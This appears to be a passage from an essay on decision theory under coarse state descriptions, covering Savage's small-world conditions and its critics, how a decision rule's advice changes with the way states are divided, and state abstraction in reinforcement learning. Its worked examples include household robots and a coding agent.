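A pseudo-microcosm is a microcosm when Q is equal to P for every event. Savage's condition for this is that, for any two prizes *f* and *f*′ and any small-world event *B* with a probability above zero,

E(*f* − *f*′ | *B*) = E(*f* − *f*′).

Learning which cell the world is in must not change the average gap between any two prizes. The prizes may be worth more in some cells than in others, so the condition would still hold if warm weather added 3 to the value of every prize, including "nothing". It fails for the car because the gap between having the car and having nothing is 10 in warm weather and 2 in cold. The condition is nearly sufficient by itself, because it implies the correct probabilities and all the postulates except the one that requires very small events. In a small world that already satisfies the postulates, checking one pair of prizes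 with different average values is enough.

Some failures would show up in a person's choices. Suppose the prizes include both the car and the bicycle, and one can also bet on a spinner that wins 80% of the time. Warm weather is the better bet when the prize is the car (5 against 4.8), but the spinner is better when the prize is the bicycle (1.8 against 1.5). This breaks the postulate about bets, so an observer could tell that something was wrong with the small world. But the car and the 0.7 share both lose four fifths of their value in cold weather, so choices among tickets for those two prizes are consistent and studying them would not reveal the error.

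A prize with the same value in all weathers would reveal it. Someone who could win a prize worth exactly 3 in either case would be just as happy to bet on warm weather as on cold, which implies a probability of 1/2. Savage points out that if a small world satisfies the postulates, two prizes of constant value are enough to guarantee that it is a microcosm. But nobody can be sure a prize has the same value in every fine state without, in Savage's words, "taking the grand world much too seriously". He says a conversation with Francesco Brambilla forced him to accept this.

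Savage's theory relies on constant outcomes elsewhere too, so its list of actions includes impossible ones, such as one that produces "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. In *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu (2018) prove that the theory needs only two constant actions of different value, as long as each action has finitely many possible outcomes. This removes most of the impossible actions, but a designer testing a small world would still have to find two outcomes that really are constant.

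Savage took some comfort from ordinary lotteries. If someone draws numbered tickets from a drum, the number affects most people's lives only through the rules of the lottery, so a car won as a prize is worth the same whichever number comes up. The condition holds if the draw is statistically independent of everything that affects what the prizes are worth. Savage felt that the risk of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a microcosm was remote, but called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution".

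The lottery is a favorable case because its organizers build the drum to be independent of everything else. Outside a lottery, the factors that determine which outcome occurs often also affect how good that outcome is. For example, a coding agent's patch is more likely to pass a weak set of tests than a strict one, and passing a weak set is worth less. Savage's optimism seems misplaced in such cases.

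### Shafer's analogy with games of chance

In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argues that people construct their small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences they use in them. He regards an expected-utility calculation as "merely an argument" that compares the decision at hand with a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. The comparison may not be convincing, and sometimes a different kind of argument is better. Shafer also thinks Savage's case for his postulates depends on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted.

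Savage's condition is one way to judge whether the comparison is convincing. A drum of numbered tickets is a game of chance, so the comparison is about as close as it can be. The weather is a poor substitute for the drum when the prize is a car, because the weather changes how much the car is worth to the winner. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019), a review, reports that Shafer's own theory of decision uses goals instead of utilities.

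In Shafer's view, people must use judgment each time they apply the theory. That is reasonable advice for a person with one decision to make, but an AI system may apply the same objective to thousands of decisions, and the analogy can be good for some and bad for others. The designer has to judge the analogy for every decision in advance or build in a way to detect the decisions for which it is bad.

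### Binmore's restriction to small worlds

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, would use Savage's theory only in small worlds. He compares economists who apply it everywhere to people who insist on using Euclid's geometry for the whole Earth. Euclid's geometry works on a small field, but the angles of a triangle covering a large part of the globe add up to more than 180 degrees.

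For Binmore, a world is small if the decision maker can think through every contingency in advance. He imagines Alice, who considers each course that events might take and asks what probabilities her gut would then suggest. Her answers will usually be inconsistent, so she adjusts them until they fit together, giving more weight to the ones she trusts. A single set of starting probabilities will then generate all her later opinions by Bayes's rule. In this account, the hard thinking comes first, and Bayes's rule just saves her from having to remember the results. Alice can do this for a game, which Binmore counts as a small world almost by definition, but not for the future of science or a financial crisis.

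He supports this reading with two of Savage's phrases, "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". Savage was describing the demand that people plan their entire lives in minute detail. Savage did conclude that people can apply the theory only by confining their attention to a small world, and he added that even a picnic or a game of chess is too complicated to plan completely. But he still judged small worlds against the grand world, as his condition shows.

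A world that is small in Binmore's sense may not meet Savage's condition. The weather lottery has only two kinds of weather and three prizes, so Alice could think through all of it in an afternoon. She might notice that a car is worth more in warm weather. But Binmore's process makes her probabilities consistent, and they can be consistent at 1/2 each while she still values the car at 6.

Binmore also considers what Alice should do after an event she never thought of. She has to refine her states, but her old probabilities cover only the old states. Binmore suggests that she give each new event a lower and an upper probability. The lower is the probability of the largest old event inside the new event, and the upper is the probability of the smallest old event that contains it. Suppose her old model had only warm and cold weather, with probability 1/2 each, and she realises that humidity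 matters. "Warm and humid" contains no old event except the impossible one, so its lower probability is 0. The smallest old event that contains it is "warm", so its upper probability is 1/2.

Alice would evaluate a gamble using a weighted average of the two. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of 0 and 1/2 is 1/4, but the geometric mean, which Binmore finds more attractive, is 0. The proposal therefore leaves much undetermined just after a refinement, which seems reasonable, since Alice has no information about humidity yet. Other papers study the same situation. *Bounded rationality and small worlds* (Grant and Quiggin, 2008) looks for conditions under which a person's model is an adequate small world even though their awareness will grow. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2025) considers decision trees that will grow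 in ways nobody can model in full detail.

### Modica's discount for an incomplete model

Savage judges small worlds by comparing them with the grand world. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, argues that this is a mistake because isolated decisions are not small versions of the grand decision, and that we should study them as they are. In his theory, people refine their states and outcomes until they have made every distinction they are aware of, but they suspect that they have missed some.

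This suspicion affects how they value an action that seems certain to produce a particular outcome. Savage's theory gives the action the same value as the outcome. Modica's theory moves the action's value closer to that of a neutral outcome, multiplying the difference from neutral by a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how far the person trusts the model. If the neutral outcome is at 0 and the factor is 0.8, an action that seems certain to lead to an outcome worth 10 is worth only 8, and one that seems certain to lead to −10 is worth −8. The person would therefore prefer getting an outcome worth 9 directly to taking an action that seems certain to lead to one worth 10.

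The discount makes people more cautious about the model as a whole but does not show which distinction is missing. One of Modica's axioms also requires that actions with seemingly certain outcomes be ranked in the same order as those outcomes. If a missing distinction makes one such action look better than another when it is worse, this kind of distrust will not correct the mistake.

### Loui's case for changing one's mind

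In *Defeasible Decisions*, Loui (1989) accepts that a larger model may reverse the conclusion of a smaller one, and he builds a method around this. Each analysis is an argument for an action, and an argument that takes more into account defeats one that takes less. In his example, he must choose between renting an Alfa and renting an economy car. The economy car has a utility of 2, and there is a 0.4 chance that his department will pay for the Alfa. Considering only the expense and the pleasure of driving it, he gives the Alfa a utility of 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't, for an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. This is more than 2, so on this analysis he should rent the Alfa.

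Then he considers how his department's chairman will react, and lowers the two utilities to 8 and −4. The Alfa's expected utility falls to 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.8, so the economy car becomes the better choice. Further considerations, such as how his colleagues will react, might reverse the decision again. Loui says that Savage's theory makes such reversals impossible by assuming that every consideration is already counted, whether or not the model mentions it.

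This is a fair description of Savage's construction, in which the small world takes its ranking from the grand one. The example departs from that construction because only the utilities change between the two calculations, while the states stay the same. If the 10 and the −1 had been averages over everything that might happen, including an angry chairman, mentioning the chairman would not have changed the totals, as Jeffrey's partition invariance requires. The first model was wrong because it valued the Alfa as though the chairman would not mind.

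People, including designers, do value things this way, though, which makes Loui's approach attractive. It also suits software, because the system has a recommendation ready whenever it runs out of time and can improve it with more time. To keep the work manageable, Loui assumes that separate considerations add up unless someone has recorded an exception. If smoking contributes −20 and cancer −50, the default for both together is −70, but the designer can enter −60 instead.

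The weak point is the rule of always preferring the larger argument. Someone who has thought of the chairman's anger but not yet of a friend's delight has taken more into account than before, but may be further from the right answer. The final advice can then depend on which considerations came up before time ran out. Loui accepts that the result may not be optimal and relies on good search strategies to find the important considerations early.

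### Kim's refinement stability

Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, asks how detailed a model must be for no further thought to change the recommended action. His example is Carl, who has inherited enough money for a trip to the Maldives but not for an expedition to Mount Everest. A friend offers him an investment that would pay for Everest if it succeeded. Carl's first model has two states (the investment succeeds or fails) and three outcomes (Everest, the Maldives or no trip).

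Carl can refine the states by asking whether the stock market will rise, which splits each of the two states into two. He can also refine the outcomes by asking whether he would reach the summit. That depends on the weather on the mountain, so "a trip to Everest" becomes an action that leads to the summit in good weather and to disappointment in bad. Savage took the same step when he treated a prize as a grand-world action. In Kim's general definition, a refinement assigns a set of finer states to each coarse state, with no overlaps or gaps, and a finer action to each coarse outcome.

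A model has *weak refinement stability* if the person's preference between any two of its actions stays the same under every refinement they would make. It has *strong refinement stability* if, under every such refinement, each coarse state also has the same probability as the set of finer states that replaces it, and the utility of each coarse outcome equals the expected utility of the finer action that replaces it.

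In the weather lottery, someone who chooses correctly among the tickets keeps the same preferences when "the car" is refined into a car worth 10 when warm and 2 when cold. But the probability of warm weather that an observer would infer changes from 5/6 to 1/2. The person's model is therefore weakly but not strongly stable under this refinement, as with a pseudo-microcosm that is not a microcosm.

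Kim says that strong stability implies weak stability, but the same lottery is a counterexample to the definitions as he writes them. A system that uses a probability of 1/2 and a utility of 6 meets both requirements for strong stability, because the probability is the same after the refinement and 6 is exactly the expected utility of the finer action. Yet the system prefers the sure share before the refinement and "the car if warm" after it. The implication requires the utilities, or at least the differences between them, to match within each cell as well as overall, which is Savage's condition again. A designer who checked only that every probability and every average utility was correct would miss this error.

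### Whether any model is detailed enough

Kim uses these definitions to argue against the view that a rational person's beliefs and desires should all fit into one all-inclusive model. Such a model could contain a complete description of every possible world, but nobody can grasp a complete description, so nobody has beliefs or desires about one. It therefore makes no sense to demand that people's beliefs and desires about complete descriptions be coherent. It would be like asking people to rank two sounds too high-pitched for them to hear.

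The alternative is a smaller model that people can understand and that is stable under refinement, but Kim doubts that one exists. Whatever model Carl starts with, he can think of something correlated with its states, such as the stock market, and change his probabilities. He can also think of something that changes his desires. After picturing himself failing to reach the summit, he may come to care more about success relative to adventure. Since this could happen with any model simple enough to understand, Kim concludes that no such model is detailed enough.

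Kim distinguishes this from the problem of computing the best move in chess. Chess has a best strategy even if nobody can find it, because the rules define what counts as winning. More computing power would not help Carl, because he lacks a standard for better and worse. Kim therefore thinks that people should construct their preferences for each decision, based on the goal they have adopted for it.

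If Kim is right, this is a problem for the idea of a true utility. But the idea does not require complete descriptions of the world. A fine state has to specify only what matters to the problem at hand, and a designer can easily grasp "clean, with a broken vase". Kim would presumably reply that almost anything could turn out to matter. He generalizes this from a few examples, however, and Savage's example of the dozen eggs, where only the brown one matters, supports the opposite view.

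Kim's test is also stricter than most decisions require. Weak stability must hold for every pair of actions in the model, including near ties, which a small change can reverse. A particular decision involves only the available actions, and the best of these remains the best if it beats the rest by more than twice the largest error in any cell, as the previous section showed. Kim's argument is therefore much stronger against a model meant for every decision than against one meant for a few. An AI system that uses a single objective for many kinds of task is closer to the first case.

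## Decision rules whose advice depends on how states are divided

The cleaning robot chose wrongly because its "clean" cell held the wrong utility for some of its actions. Splitting a cell can also change which action is recommended when every utility in the table is right. In that case, the problem is in the probabilities or in how the decision rule combines them with the utilities.

Suppose a bet on a ball drawn from an urn pays 10 if the ball is red and nothing otherwise, and the alternative is 4 for sure. Someone who knows nothing about the mix of colors might give the same probability to every possibility on their list. If the list is "red" and "not red", the bet is worth 5, which is better than the sure 4. If the list is "red", "blue" and "green", the bet is worth about 3.3, and the sure 4 is better. If the list is "light red", "dark red" and "not red", the bet is worth about 6.7. Listing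 enough non-red or red possibilities brings the bet's value as close to 0 or 10 as one likes.

The bet pays the same in every fine state within a cell, so none of the payoffs in the table are averages. In Savage's car example, a wrong probability made up for a wrong utility, but here there is no wrong utility for a wrong probability to offset.

### Copying a column

The Laplace rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to give equal probabilities to the states whose probabilities are unknown and then maximize expected utility. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) shows its weakness in an example with two options and two states.

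| | State 1 | State 2 | Value with equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Option B | 1 | 7 | 4 |

If state 2 appears twice, with the same utilities both times, each column gets a third of the probability. The expected utility of A falls to 4 and that of B rises to 5, so the rule now recommends B instead of A.

In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor proposed an axiom called column duplication, which requires that adding a copy of a column not change the ranking of the options. Jeffrey's averaging rule satisfies it because the copies have to share the original column's probability. The Laplace rule violates it because it gives every column, including each copy, the same probability.

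Two well-known rules that use no probabilities also satisfy it. *Maximin* picks the option with the best worst case, which here is A, since its worst utility is 2 and B's is 1. *Minimax regret* measures how far each option falls short of the best one in each state, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. A falls short by 0 and 5 and B by 7 and 0, so this rule also picks A. Copying a column only repeats existing numbers, so it cannot change a minimum or a maximum.

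A rule that passes this test can still give wrong advice from a coarse table, because a real split usually reveals different outcomes within a cell. Scrubbing a room was worth 7 on average when it left the room clean, so a maximin robot with 7 in that cell would treat a dirty room, at 0, as the worst result of scrubbing. Splitting the cell reveals a damaged room at −50. If the designer had entered −50 originally, the split would have changed nothing. The right number for a cell therefore depends on the decision rule, because expected utility needs the average and maximin needs the minimum.

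### Gustafsson's impossibility theorem

Gustafsson proves that no rule for choosing without probabilities can satisfy both column duplication and four other attractive conditions. The first two are that preferences are transitive and that adding an option doesn't change how two others compare. The third, *symmetry*, is that two options are equally good if they differ only by swapping their outcomes between two states, neither of which seems more probable than the other. The fourth, *dominance*, is that one option is better than another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

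The proof needs only three options. States 2a and 2b come from splitting state 2.

| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Option C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before state 2 was split into 2a and 2b, A had payoffs of 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while B had payoffs of 1 and 2. Symmetry made A and B equally good, and by column duplication they remain equally good after the split. B and C differ only in that their payoffs in states 1 and 2b are swapped, so symmetry makes them equally good too. By transitivity, A and C must then be equally good, although C has a higher payoff in state 2a and the same payoffs elsewhere.

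Maximin and minimax regret both rate the three options as equal, so they violate dominance. One possible repair to maximin is the *leximin* rule, which compares the second-worst outcomes when the worst ones tie. But leximin's ranking again depends on how states are divided. A and B tie before the split, but B ranks higher afterwards because its outcomes from worst to best are 1, 2, 2 and A's are 1, 1, 2.

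Minimax regret can also reverse its ranking of two options when a third becomes available. If the first table gains an option that yields 0 in state 1 and 14 in state 2, A's largest shortfall rises from 5 to 12 while B's stays at 7, so B now ranks above A. This is a drawback for an AI system that keeps acquiring new actions.

Ken Binmore rejects the Laplace rule because it violates column duplication. Gustafsson replies that this objection is too strong, because it would also rule out every plausible rival.

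The proof applies symmetry both before and after the split, and someone who assigns probabilities to the states would not accept both steps. Suppose states 1 and 2 are equally likely, and so are the two halves of state 2. The probabilities are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which makes A and B worth 1.5 each and C worth 1.75. All five conditions hold, because symmetry does not apply to B and C when state 1 is more probable than state 2b. Gustafsson's symmetry condition treats having no opinion about two states like believing that they are equally likely. Defenders of maximin and minimax regret cannot object to this, since, as Gustafsson notes, their rules have the same feature. But the theorem is a good reason for a designer to supply probabilities, even rough ones.

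Another way to avoid the problem would be to adopt a principle that determines which list of states is correct. Gustafsson considers counting two states as different exactly when some possible option has different outcomes in them. Blue and green would then be separate states, because somebody could offer a bet on blue. The principle has to cover all possible options, not just the available ones, because otherwise a newly available option could change the list of states and therefore the ranking of the other options. But as Gustafsson admits, this would probably make the number of states enormous. For example, somebody could also offer a bet on whether the ball comes out in an even-numbered second, so states would have to be divided by that too.

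Giving equal probabilities to outcomes instead of states does not help either. Options A and C each have two possible outcomes, 1 and 2, so they would tie even though C dominates A.

### States that depend on the action

A table can mislead even when its probabilities are accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he should not study because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail.

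Suppose that passing is worth 10 and the effort of studying is worth −1. If the student gives "pass" the same probability *p* whatever he does, studying has an expected value of 10*p* − 1 and not studying has an expected value of 10*p*. Not studying comes out higher for every *p* because the table omits the fact that studying makes "pass" more likely. The advice reverses if the states specify how passing depends on studying.

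| | Passes only if he studies (0.5) | Passes anyway (0.3) | Fails anyway (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | 9 | −1 | 7 |
| Don't study | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |

The philosopher David Lewis called states like these *dependency hypotheses*. Each one specifies how everything the agent cares about depends on the agent's present actions. Lewis's version of causal decision theory uses the formula

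EU(*A*) = Σ P(*S*) × u(*A* & *S*), summed over the states *S*,

but only when the states are dependency hypotheses. With other partitions the formula can fail completely. If each state is a set of possible worlds that are all equally good, for example, the state already settles the utility and every action gets the same score.

The choice of states also matters in Newcomb's problem, a standard test case for causal theories. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes, because the choice cannot affect the prediction and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque one.

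But suppose the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. With dollars as utilities, Lewis's formula would give 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 for taking one box and 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 for taking both. Some philosophers think taking one box is right, but a causal theory should not recommend it just because someone divided the states differently.

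Joyce's partition-invariant version replaces P(*S*) with the probability that *S* would be true if the agent did *A*. The student would pass with probability 0.8 if he studied and 0.3 if he did not, so the table with only "pass" and "fail" gives 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 1 = 7 for studying and 0.3 × 10 = 3 for not studying, which correctly favors studying. If a cell contains fine states with different values, Joyce averages those values using probabilities that are also calculated on the supposition that the agent does *A*. This average is a causal version of m(*c*, *a*), the number required for each cell and action in the cleaning robot example.

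The same change fixes Newcomb's problem. Let *q* be the probability that the predictor expected one box. If the agent took one box, the prediction would be right with probability *q*, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000*q*. If the agent took both, the prediction would be right with probability 1 − *q*, so taking both is worth $1,000(1 − *q*) + $1,001,000*q* = $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000, as it is when the states are the two predictions.

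Howard Sobel proved that a formula that uses the utility of an action and a state together needs a special partition of the states, while one that uses the utility of the action *given* the state works with any partition.

None of these theories removes the need for causal knowledge. Lewis uses it to define the states, while Joyce uses it to set the probabilities, so a student with false beliefs about the effects of studying will choose wrongly under either theory. The advantage of Joyce's theory is that it works with whatever states are convenient. An AI system that takes probabilities from records can still repeat the student's mistake. If 70% of past patches passed their tests, and a coding agent uses 0.7 for "tests pass" whichever patch it submits, it will submit the patch that takes the least effort.

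### Risk-weighted expected utility

Expected utility requires only that each cell contain the right average for each action. These averages are not enough for Buchak's theory of risk, which allows a person to give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. To value an action, one starts with the utility of its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well and r expresses the person's attitude to risk. In Buchak's example of a cautious person, r(*p*) = *p*², so an improvement with probability 1/2 is multiplied by only 1/4.

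Consider an invented gamble on two fair coins.

| | Second coin heads | Second coin tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coin heads | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| First coin tails | 8 | 4 | 6 |

If a table records only the first coin, the gamble looks like a sure 6, which is better than a sure 5. The full table shows a 3/4 chance of at least 4, a 1/2 chance of at least 8 and a 1/4 chance of 12. The cautious person squares these probabilities and values the gamble at 4 × 9/16 + 4 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/16 = 3.5, so the sure 5 is better. Someone who maximizes expected utility values the gamble at 6 using either table.

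This problem underlies Briggs's objection, in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, 2015), that Buchak's theory makes decisions harder to simplify. Briggs's example is a frozen yogurt that may be cursed, may come with a free topping, and may have a harmful additive in the topping. Someone who maximizes expected utility can merge the three cursed states into one by averaging them. Under Buchak's theory, according to Briggs, the value of the cursed states also depends on what happens in the states without a curse.

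Buchak replies that this is true only of some groupings. Merging works if the cells are *contiguous*, meaning that no outcome outside a cell ranks between two outcomes inside it. The cursed outcomes have utilities from −50 to −30 and the others from 10 to 30, so "cursed" and "not cursed" are contiguous cells. "Topping" and "no topping" are not, because their outcomes are interleaved.

In the coin gamble, the contiguous cells are {0, 4} and {8, 12}. The lower pair contributes 4 × (9/16 − 1/4) = 1.25 to the total, and the upper pair contributes 8 × (1/4 − 1/16) + 12 × 1/16 = 2.25. Changing the 12 to 20 would change only the upper pair's contribution. Buchak concedes that these contributions do not separate into a probability and a utility, and that with more than two cells they also depend on the probabilities of the other cells. But each cell has a fixed sure equivalent. For example, replacing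 both the 0 and the 4 with 5/3 would leave the gamble's value at 3.5.

The reply is good enough for a person deciding about a yogurt, but it helps a designer less, because whether a cell is contiguous depends on the action. Another bet on the same two coins might have its outcomes in a different order and require different cells. If a system has many actions, a single coarse partition would have to suit all of them.

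Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that Buchak's theory is by nature a grand-world theory, although its motivation comes from small-world problems such as the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people favor certainty in a way that expected utility does not allow. They find that the theory's standard form is risk-seeking instead of risk-averse on one natural grand-world version of these gambles. A decision rule chosen to make an AI system cautious can therefore make it reckless when the states are described in more detail.

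### How people respond to the list

People estimate probabilities as though they partly followed the Laplace rule. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five studies in which judged probabilities leaned toward equality across whatever events the question listed. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start with equal probabilities and adjust them too little. The bias was weaker in people who knew the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

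*Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2007) describes one of the experiments. Fox and Clemen asked business students at Duke University how likely it was that recent graduates' salaries fell in various ranges. The answers depended strongly on how finely the question divided each range when the graduates were from Harvard Law School, but much less when they were from the students' own program.

One explanation is that a longer list reminds people of things they had overlooked. In a 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, car mechanics judged how likely a particular part was to keep a car from starting. Their answers depended on whether the question listed the part's components. The mechanics must have known about these components but may not have thought of them all.

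Forgetting cannot be the full explanation, though. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich compared two ways of asking about next week's weather. "Will Sunday be hotter than any other day?" prompts people to consider two possibilities, while "Will the hottest day be Sunday?" prompts them to consider seven. Answers leaned toward 1/2 in the first case and 1/7 in the second, though people presumably remembered all seven days in both cases. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication, confirmed most of these findings with weaker effects, but found no consistent support for one of the questions or for the last of the original studies.

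Even a partial bias toward equal probabilities can reverse a decision. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judged probability as a mixture of the support for an event and a prior belief that all the events are equally likely. Suppose a person's evidence supports a probability of 0.2 for a red ball and has a weight of 0.6. On the list "red, not red", the judged probability of red is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.32. On the list "red, blue, green", it is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.25. A bet that pays 10 if the ball is red is then worth 3.2 with the first list and about 2.5 with the second, so it beats a sure 3 only with the first.

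If the weights stay the same, asking both questions reveals the bias. The two answers differ by about 0.067, which is the weight of the equal prior times the difference between 1/2 and 1/3. That weight is therefore 0.4, and subtracting its effect recovers the 0.2. Clemen and Ulu also propose a correction based on their model, with preliminary evidence that it works. A designer who gets probabilities from experts could at least vary the list and check whether the answers change.

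### Ahn and Ergin's model

Ahn and Ergin build a theory of choice on these findings. Each event *E* has a weight v(*E*). If a description lists the events *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ, the person gives *E*ᵢ the probability

v(*E*ᵢ) / [v(*E*₁) + … + v(*E*ₙ)]

and maximizes expected utility with these probabilities. If the weight of a combined event always equals the sum of the weights of its parts, the list makes no difference. If all events have the same weight, the theory reduces to the Laplace rule.

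Suppose that red, blue and green each have a weight of 1. The bet on red is then worth 10/3 when the description lists the three colors, and 10 / (1 + v(not red)) when it lists only "red" and "not red". The two values are equal if "not red" has a weight of 2. But "not red" may have a lower weight because it does not bring both other colors fully to mind. If its weight is below 1.5, the rule values the bet above the sure 4 when the description lists only "red" and "not red".

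In this model, dividing green into light and dark green may change the probability of red, but the odds of red against blue stay at v(red) to v(blue). A designer who knew that a system's probabilities worked this way could trust its comparisons between unsplit cells.

Ahn and Ergin apply the model to insurance. One policy has a $500 deductible for surgery. Another has a $500 deductible for laminotomy, an operation on the spine, and a $500 deductible for all other surgery. The coverage is the same, but a customer who had never considered needing a laminotomy might pay more for the second policy. Ahn and Ergin assume that someone comparing two policies considers every event that either one mentions. Reading a third, more detailed policy can therefore change how the person compares the first two.

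Describing the states in more detail sometimes corrects a mistake. The 18th-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert argued that the chance of getting at least one head in two coin tosses is 2/3, because he considered three cases equally likely: heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads. Splitting the first case by the result of the second toss gives four equally likely cases and the correct answer, 3/4. The coin's symmetry justifies the longer list, but nothing similar justifies one for an urn of unknown contents.

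In this theory, a new description changes the probabilities but never the utilities. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich, 2018) contrasts this theory with one in which both can change. Fixed utilities suit the bet on red, which pays the same on blue as on green, but not the cleaning robot, whose "clean" cell contains outcomes of very different value.

### Equal probabilities for reward functions

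The same problem can arise when an AI system is unsure what its user wants. Suppose the numbers in Gustafsson's first table apply to a household robot that can vacuum now (option A) or wait (option B). The columns are two reward functions that the owner might have, one that rewards a clean floor soon and one that rewards quiet. If each has probability 1/2, the robot vacuums. Then an engineer, meaning only to add detail, replaces "quiet" with "quiet for a sleeping baby" and "quiet for a phone call", both of which score the two actions exactly as "quiet" did. If each of the three reward functions gets probability 1/3, the robot waits, because the total probability that the owner wants quiet has risen from 1/2 to 2/3.

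Evidence about the owner can undo this. If the owner does something that is twice as likely under "clean floor" as under either version of "quiet", the probability of "clean floor" returns to 1/2. But the robot gets no such correction if it has to act before it sees any evidence, or if its observations fit all three reward functions equally well.

The designer can instead set the probability of "quiet" first and then divide it between the two versions. The designer must then judge which reward functions are versions of the same thing, which equal probabilities had seemed to make unnecessary. The designer can also easily test the system against Milnor's axiom by copying one of the reward functions on the list, running the system again, and seeing whether its choice changes.

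Replacing the list with a continuous range does not avoid the difficulty. Suppose the owner would spend somewhere between 1 and 100 minutes to save a vase. If the designer spreads the probability evenly over this range, a vase is worth 50.5 minutes on average. But the designer could describe the same range as 0.01 to 1 vases per minute. Spreading the probability evenly over that scale makes a vase worth about 4.7 minutes on average. A robot that can save a vase by working 10 minutes longer would do so on the first scale but not on the second. Both scales cover the same possibilities, so the designer needs evidence about the owner, such as past choices between time and breakages, to decide how to spread the probability.

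## Merging states in reinforcement learning

In an MDP, the system can pass through a cell as well as end in one. It chooses whether to head for a cell and what to do once there, and merging two states can make both choices wrong.

Engineers merge states because the full list is usually too long to work with. For example, the number of states a robot has to consider grows exponentially with the number of objects it handles (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, 2017). A *state abstraction* is a rule that assigns each state of an MDP to a cell, and the cells then serve as the states of a smaller MDP. Suppose for now that the original states are fine states, so that the rewards of the original MDP reflect everything the designer cares about.

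### Averaging over a cell

The smaller MDP needs a reward and a set of transition probabilities for each action in each cell. The usual formulas are

R(*c*, *a*) = Σ w(*s*) × r(*s*, *a*)

T(*c*′ | *c*, *a*) = Σ w(*s*) × P(*c*′ | *s*, *a*),

both summed over the fine states *s* in cell *c*. Here r(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in *s*, P(*c*′ | *s*, *a*) is the chance that this takes the system into cell *c*′, and w(*s*) is the weight of *s*. The weights in a cell cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman place no other restriction on them, so two engineers can start from the same MDP and the same cells and build different smaller MDPs.

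When a system learns from experience, the weights depend on the policy it followed while collecting the data. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) defines the weight of a fine state for an action as its share of the times the system took that action in the cell. If the system has taken an action 100 times in a cell, and was in state *s* on 90 of those occasions, *s* has a weight of 0.9 for that action. Another policy may visit the same fine states in different proportions, and the averages will then be wrong for it.

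### Two routes to a button

In this invented example, cell X contains two fine states, x1 and x2. Pressing a button gives a reward of 10 in x1 and −10 in x2. Walking away gives no reward, and either choice ends the episode. The left route leads to x1 90% of the time and to x2 otherwise. The right route reverses these probabilities but gives a reward of 3 on the way.

So far the system has always gone left and pressed. It estimates the value of "press in X" as 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, which is correct for the left route. But the smaller MDP has only one value for pressing in X, so a planner adds the 3 from the right route to the 8 and calculates 11 for going right and pressing.

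| Plan | Planner's estimate | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then press | 8 | 8 |
| Right, then press | 11 | −5 |
| Left, then walk away | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then walk away | 3 | 3 |

The planner goes right and presses, which really gives 3 + 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −5.

No choice of weights would make the planner go left. Whatever value it gives to being in X, it adds 3 for arriving by the right route, so going right always looks better. With data from the right route, pressing has a value of −8, so the planner goes right and walks away. That earns 3, which is less than the 8 from going left and pressing.

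A system that keeps learning will end up earning the same 3 per trip. Suppose it has gone left 1,000 times, then switches to the right route and keeps averaging the rewards from all its presses. The average stays above zero until the system has been in x2 as often as in x1, which takes about 1,000 more trips at an average reward of −5 each. The system then stops pressing the button, so it gets no new data about it and its reward stays at 3.

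If X were split by the route taken, pressing would be worth 8 after going left and −8 after going right, so the planner would correctly go left. Splitting X into x1 and x2 would be better still, because the system could go left and press only in x1, for an average of 9.

### Losing the Markov property

Cell X breaks the rule that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, because pressing gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 after the left route and 0.1 after the right one.

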